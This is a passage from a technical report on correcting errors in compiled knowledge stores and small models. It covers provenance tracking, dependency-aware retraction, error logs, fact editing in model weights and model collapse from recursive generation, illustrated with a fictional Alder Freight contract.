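Deleting every mention of a trait doesn't stop the student from learning it either, as the number lists show. Nief and colleagues describe work by Schrodi and colleagues that eliminated the effect by leaving out of training the tokens where the teacher and student made different predictions. This is a poor remedy for compiled facts, because a teacher that has read the Alder Freight contract differs from its student most at the word "thirty". Leaving out such tokens would also remove the fact that the office wanted the student to learn.

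## Correcting and updating compiled knowledge

A wrong entry in a knowledge store is quick to correct if its record shows where it came from. If the error is in a small model's weights, the model may still give the old answer after a correction when a question is worded in a way that nobody thought to test.

### Tracing one wrong entry

Suppose the store lists Alder Freight's notice period as 90 days, and an employee notices that the period in the contract is 30. The system's log shows which entry the answer came from, and that entry's record lists AF-120, the unsigned draft, as its source. The teacher had labelled the draft as signed, so the rules for choosing between versions selected it.

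A teacher that mislabelled one draft may have mislabelled others, so fixing only this entry could leave similar errors uncorrected. In Wild and colleagues' database, every claim has a run number that identifies the extraction program, model and prompt used to produce it, so one search can list every claim from the same run. If the run produced 1,200 entries, 90 of them from drafts and amendments, a person could recheck those 90 in 45 minutes at 30 seconds each.

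The office then withdraws or replaces the wrong entries. It shouldn't erase them, because a copy may remain in the search index or on another laptop, and the next compile run may create the same entry again. Wild and colleagues' database keeps the row and marks it as deleted, using what programmers call a *tombstone*. When a newer entry replaces an old one, a "superseded_by" field links the two. A separate list records pending additions and removals for the search index. The database also rejects a second copy of the same claim from the same document, although a reworded copy could still get in.

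Most of this depends on information that the system must save when it creates the entry.

| What to record | What it makes possible later |
|---|---|
| Source document, its version and the quotation | Checking the entry, and finding it when the source changes |
| Program, model and prompt | Finding other entries that may share the error |
| Other entries used to produce this one | Finding what else needs correcting |
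| Current state and any replacement | Answering questions about the past without using old facts for current ones |

*MemShift* (2026) adds the version of any definition the entry depends on. If the office changes its definition of a "long" notice period from 60 days to 45, its list of contracts with long notice periods becomes wrong even though no contract has changed.

According to *Graph-Mediated Large Language Model Systems in the Agentic Era* (2026), withdrawing an entry can leave its old evidence in place, but a legal request to erase personal data requires deleting the source, everything derived from it and any saved copies.

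### Entries that depend on other entries

Suppose Alder Freight's notice period changes from 30 days to 60. The store may also hold a deadline for giving notice, calculated from the old figure, and a plan to switch suppliers based on that deadline. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PACMI*, describe a system that follows such links. It marks the old fact as superseded, a conclusion drawn from it as needing verification, and a decision based on that conclusion as historical. Unrelated entries stay active, even if their wording is similar. The old text remains available for questions such as what the notice period was last year.

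The idea comes from the truth maintenance systems of the 1970s, which recorded the reasons for each conclusion and withdrew the conclusion when its reasons failed. On 300 test questions, Wang and colleagues' system made 3 errors when it followed the links and 11 when it didn't, a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers supplied the links by hand, so the test doesn't show whether a model can record them correctly.

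*Keep Your Receipts* (Choudhary, 2026) tested that harder step. Claude Sonnet built a store from 300 abstracts of cancer research, 61 of them from papers since retracted. The store held 24,381 items, including claims, decisions that two names meant the same thing, facts inferred from other facts, and summaries. Before any cleanup, 32.2% of test searches returned at least one item that the model would no longer produce from the remaining papers. The usual cleanup, deleting the claims taken directly from the retracted papers, lowered this only to 28.0%.

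Choudhary therefore had the model write a *receipt* when it created each item. A receipt lists one or more sets of evidence, each supposedly enough on its own to support the item. When a paper is withdrawn, code keeps an item only if at least one of its sets doesn't use that paper. This took at most 21 milliseconds, needed no further model calls and lowered the share of contaminated searches to 0.8%. Writing the receipts cost about 30 cents.

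The receipts were sometimes wrong. To check them, Choudhary removed the withdrawn evidence and asked the model five times whether it would still reach the same conclusion. Across ten further random withdrawals, 18% of the receipts for matched names wrongly kept an item, as did 41% of those for summaries. A summary makes several claims, so evidence for one sentence could keep the whole summary in the store. Receipts for individual sentences agreed with the check 88–100% of the time, which is another reason to limit each entry to a single fact. The check can also be wrong, because a model may reproduce a retracted finding from memory.

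A small office could follow a simpler rule of deleting everything that relied on the withdrawn document in any way, then recompiling what the other documents support. In Choudhary's test, the deletion step removed all the contamination and lost at most 1.6 percentage points of the useful results.

Rebuilding the whole store is a poor way to find out what changed. Two builds from the same 300 abstracts differed in 29,475 items, while leaving out the 61 retracted papers accounted for only 6,248. A rebuild would also replace many entries that people had already checked.

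Some errors come from the surrounding software rather than from how the teacher reads the documents. During Choudhary's study, a program saved a usage-limit message as the model's answer to 1,123 prompts, and two builds contained no facts. Counting the entries from each document is an easy way to catch such failures.

### What it costs to keep the index current

After a correction, the search index has to change too. Searching by meaning relies on *embeddings*, lists of numbers that are similar for texts with similar meanings. Takahashi, Wild and Uraki (2026), in *Cost Scales with Change, Not Corpus Size*, measured the upkeep of an index that reduces each list of 256 numbers to 32. They started with artificial embeddings for 3,000 documents and added 120 at a time until there were 9,000. At that size, updating the index took 8.4 milliseconds and rebuilding it took 283. Both methods returned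 the same search results. The update was faster because it processed only the new batch instead of every document.

This study timed index upkeep, not rereading documents and rewriting facts. It used no language model, and the timings exclude making the embeddings. Every update added documents, so the study didn't test revisions or deletions. Takahashi and colleagues describe their speedups as best-case figures.

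For an office, even the slower method takes less than a third of a second. At the speeds assumed earlier for the office laptop, the teacher needs more than five minutes to compile one transcript, so rereading makes up nearly all of the maintenance term in the break-even formula. The amount of rereading per change depends on the kind of store. A contract amendment may affect one or two separate facts, while a new source may affect many pages of a linked wiki.

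Takahashi and colleagues also tested a switch to a new embedding model. They made new embeddings for about 10% of the documents and used them to convert the remaining old embeddings into close approximations of new ones. However, they simulated the switch as a rotation of the old embeddings with a little noise, which is the kind of change their method is designed to reverse. An office with 10,000 short entries can probably embed them all again, and a keyword index such as Jo's has no embeddings to replace.

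### Preventing the same error next time

If a teacher keeps making the same mistake, correcting its entries one by one is wasteful. Ming and colleagues' wiki system keeps an *Error Book*, a file of recurring compilation errors and rules for avoiding them. It works in five steps:

1. After each batch, code looks for structural faults, and a model looks for unsupported facts and contradictions between pages.
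2. The system identifies a likely cause, such as linking to a page without checking that it exists.
3. It turns the cause into a written rule.
4. It adds all open rules to the teacher's prompt for later batches.
5. It periodically rechecks the affected pages and closes the rule if the error has gone.

The system also repairs existing pages. Code fixes broken links and index errors after every batch, and a model periodically handles problems that require reading, such as unsupported facts.

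Without the Error Book, the wiki's scores on the three public question sets fell by 3.4 to 4.0 points. That test removed both the rules and the repairs, so it doesn't show which helped. Most of the errors were structural. Across four wikis, broken links made up 29–64% of the recorded errors and badly formatted source references 19–29%. Unsupported facts made up 6–13% and contradictions 2–7%. A store of separate facts has few links to break, so it might gain less from an Error Book.

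A useful rule for the Alder Freight error would be to treat an amendment as a draft unless both firms have signed it. Adding the rule to the prompt affects only later documents, so the office must also apply it to entries already in the store. It should keep the 90 rechecked entries as a test set. If it instead closes a rule when a model no longer finds the error, it may do so too early, because that model may miss the same errors as the teacher.

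### Retraining, replacing an adapter or editing a fact

To correct an error in a program or a skill file, the office only needs to edit the file and rerun its tests. If the wrong notice period is in a student model's weights, the office can retrain the model, replace an adapter or edit the fact directly in the weights.

The cleanest way to retrain is to start again from the original model with corrected training text. To do this, the office needs to know which training texts came from the wrong entry, so it must also record the source of each text. Dennis and colleagues' procedure models take 30–50 minutes to rebuild on eight data-centre GPUs. Training the existing student on the new figure is quicker but may not remove the old one. *The Future of Facts* (2026) reports that a model updated this way can give the new answer when asked the question, but accept both the old and new answers as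 correct when asked to verify them.

When each contract has its own adapter or cartridge, the office has to retrain only the one for the contract that changed. A single adapter that covers 99 documents has to be retrained on all 99 when any one of them changes.

*Knowledge editing* changes selected weights so that the model gives a new answer to a particular question. The most common approach treats a layer's table of weights $W$ as a lookup. With $k$ for the model's internal state on the question, the layer returns $Wk$. The editor works out which output $v$ would make the model give the new answer, then changes the table:

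$$W'=W+\frac{(v-Wk)k^\top}{\lVert k\rVert^2}$$

Multiplying $W'$ by $k$ now gives exactly $v$. Practical editors add terms to limit the effect on other questions. In *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization* (Jung, Son and Lim, 2026), the methods tested took 3 to 28 seconds per edit.

### Whether edits hold

Jung and colleagues applied a long series of edits, one at a time, to two small models and tested the models after the last edit. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for their method, GLIME, and for AlphaEdit, the strongest older method they tried.

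| Model and method | Edited question, conventional scoring | Edited question, free answer | Rephrased question, free answer | Question needing a further fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, AlphaEdit | 91 | 60 | 51 | 8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, GLIME | 94 | 83 | 80 | 18 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, AlphaEdit | 99 | 20 | 39 | 8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GLIME | 96 | 77 | 81 | 17 |

Conventional scoring shows the model the earlier tokens of the correct answer while it predicts the next one. A real user doesn't supply those tokens, so answers the model generates on its own are the better guide, and AlphaEdit does much worse on them. GLIME's edits usually survived rephrasing but rarely helped with questions that required combining the new fact with another. They also changed many answers to unrelated questions, where the Llama model edited with GLIME scored only 38% for keeping its original behavior.

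*EngramEdit* (Cai, Wei and colleagues, 2026) handles rephrased questions better by editing a different part of the model. Some recent models have a table of trained entries for short sequences of words, separate from their main weights. After 2,000 edits to this table, the model gave the new answer to 97% of rephrased questions, compared with 67% for the strongest competing method. Both methods scored about 99% on the original wording. EngramEdit works only with models that have such a table.

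Updating facts that depend on an edited fact is harder. Suppose a model has learned that Alder Freight's head office is in Leeds and is then taught that it has moved to Lyon. The model may correctly answer "Lyon" but still say that the head office is in Britain. Shi (2026), in *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, tested this with 213 questions on three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. The models had to answer without writing out their reasoning. After ordinary training on a new fact, they could repeat it 97–100% of the time but correctly answered only about 30% of the questions that built on it. With facts they already knew, they correctly answered 51–54% of such questions.

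Shi traces the problem to where training stores the fact. To get from the head office to its country, the model needs "Lyon" in its middle layers, but ordinary training mostly changes later layers, which produce the words of the answer. When Shi inserted the model's own internal state for the new fact into a middle layer, accuracy on Qwen2.5-7B roughly doubled, so the model could still do the second step. Shi then trained the models to produce that state themselves, which raised accuracy to 62–71%. But each test case had its own adapter, so it is unclear whether hundreds of such changes would work together in one model.

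Long series of edits have also damaged models. In *Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found a feedback loop in which each edit enlarges the edited weights, and larger weights lead the editor to make a larger change next time. If each edit enlarged the weights by 0.1%, 5,000 edits would enlarge them about 148-fold. Liu and colleagues prevent this by scaling every new $v$ to the normal size in the unedited model. After 19,086 edits to Llama 3 8B, their method scored 93% on the edited questions and 88% on rephrased ones. AlphaEdit scored 22% on the edited questions, and MEMIT, an older method, scored 1%. On another test, Qwen2.5 edited with the new method scored 90% on the edited questions but 55% on rephrased ones.

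Thousands of edits are therefore possible, but later training can undo them. *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Your Edits?* (2025) found that further training usually weakened earlier edits, even when that training only added an adapter. An office that edits a notice period in its model and then trains the model to write shorter answers should check again that the model gives the correct period.

For most offices, it would be safer to put the corrected fact in a store, have the small model read it with each relevant question, and retrain the model later. Editing the model makes sense when it has to answer without a lookup and no other facts depend on the corrected one. In either case, the test should include questions that ask for the fact in several wordings, questions that build on it, and questions about facts that shouldn't have changed.

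### Compiling from compiled text

Errors are much harder to trace when one compile run uses the output of an earlier run as its source. Suppose a wiki page gives the 90-day notice period, and a year later a new teacher compiles entries from the wiki. The new entry quotes the page accurately, so it passes the quotation check, but its provenance leads to the page and not to the unsigned draft. If the old page stays in use, the store also seems to have two sources that agree.

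Rare facts are the most likely to disappear. Suppose each rewrite has a 10% chance of dropping any given sentence. A fact stated once, as a contract's notice period usually is, has a 35% chance of surviving ten rewrites. A fact stated in five places, each of which can disappear independently, has an 88% chance of surviving in at least one.

In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of repeatedly rewriting lessons for solving visual puzzles. GPT-5.4 first solved all 19 puzzles without notes, then wrote lessons from the correct solutions and revised them after every puzzle. After ten rounds, it solved only 53% of the same puzzles. When it wrote the lessons from all the solutions at once, it still solved every puzzle.

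The fall from 100% probably overstates the damage, because the test used only puzzles the model had already solved. In a repeat with 33 puzzles and ten runs, average accuracy still fell from 58.5% without notes to 38.5% after ten rounds of revision. One cause was that rewriting removed the conditions under which a lesson applied, much as a careless summary might drop "on orders over $500" from a delivery term. In other tests, keeping the original records worked about as well as using the rewritten lessons.

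Training models on other models' output can cause a similar loss, known as *model collapse*. As *Context Collapse* (2026) recounts, Shumailov and colleagues showed in 2024 that when successive generations of models are trained on generated text, they first lose rare events and later produce only a narrow range of output. Sampling alone can cause the first stage. Suppose one in 1,000 of a model's texts mentions a fact, and the model writes 1,000 texts to train its successor. There is a 37% chance that none mentions the fact, in which case neither the successor nor any model trained only on the successor's output can learn it. The decline can be hard to notice because, as *SynthSentry* (2026) notes, language models can remain fluent while their facts deteriorate.

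The early experiments led to predictions that generated text would ruin future models, but later work found that the outcome depends on what happens to the original data. Several studies summarised in *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration* (2026) found that adding generated data to the real data, instead of replacing the real data, prevents complete collapse. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) lists the quality of the first model, the share of real data and the size of each training set as the deciding factors. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) finds that, in a simplified mathematical model, collapse is inevitable when generated data fully replaces real data, but keeping even 1% real data changes the outcome.

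Generated data can do harm even when it doesn't cause complete collapse. *Context Collapse* also cites a proof that as little as 0.1% generated data can stop a model from improving as its training set grows. The newest work, *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse* (November 2026), estimates the risk that a rare kind of output will disappear within a set number of generations. It trains each model on a fixed mixture of new real data and its predecessor's output, and bases the estimate on measurements from a single generation.

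This loop begins when the student's answers, or entries written from earlier entries, replace a contract as the source. Training a student once on a teacher's restatements of the contract doesn't create the loop, because the teacher has the original contract in its prompt.

The office should therefore keep its original documents, label all generated text as generated, and recompile only from the originals. When the office changes its teacher, it should give the new one the contracts and minutes, not the old store. Two runs will word many facts differently, so code should compare fixed fields such as supplier, property and value. People can review the entries where those fields differ. A store written from a teacher's memory has no originals, so if a newer teacher disagrees with it, the office will need an outside source to decide between them.
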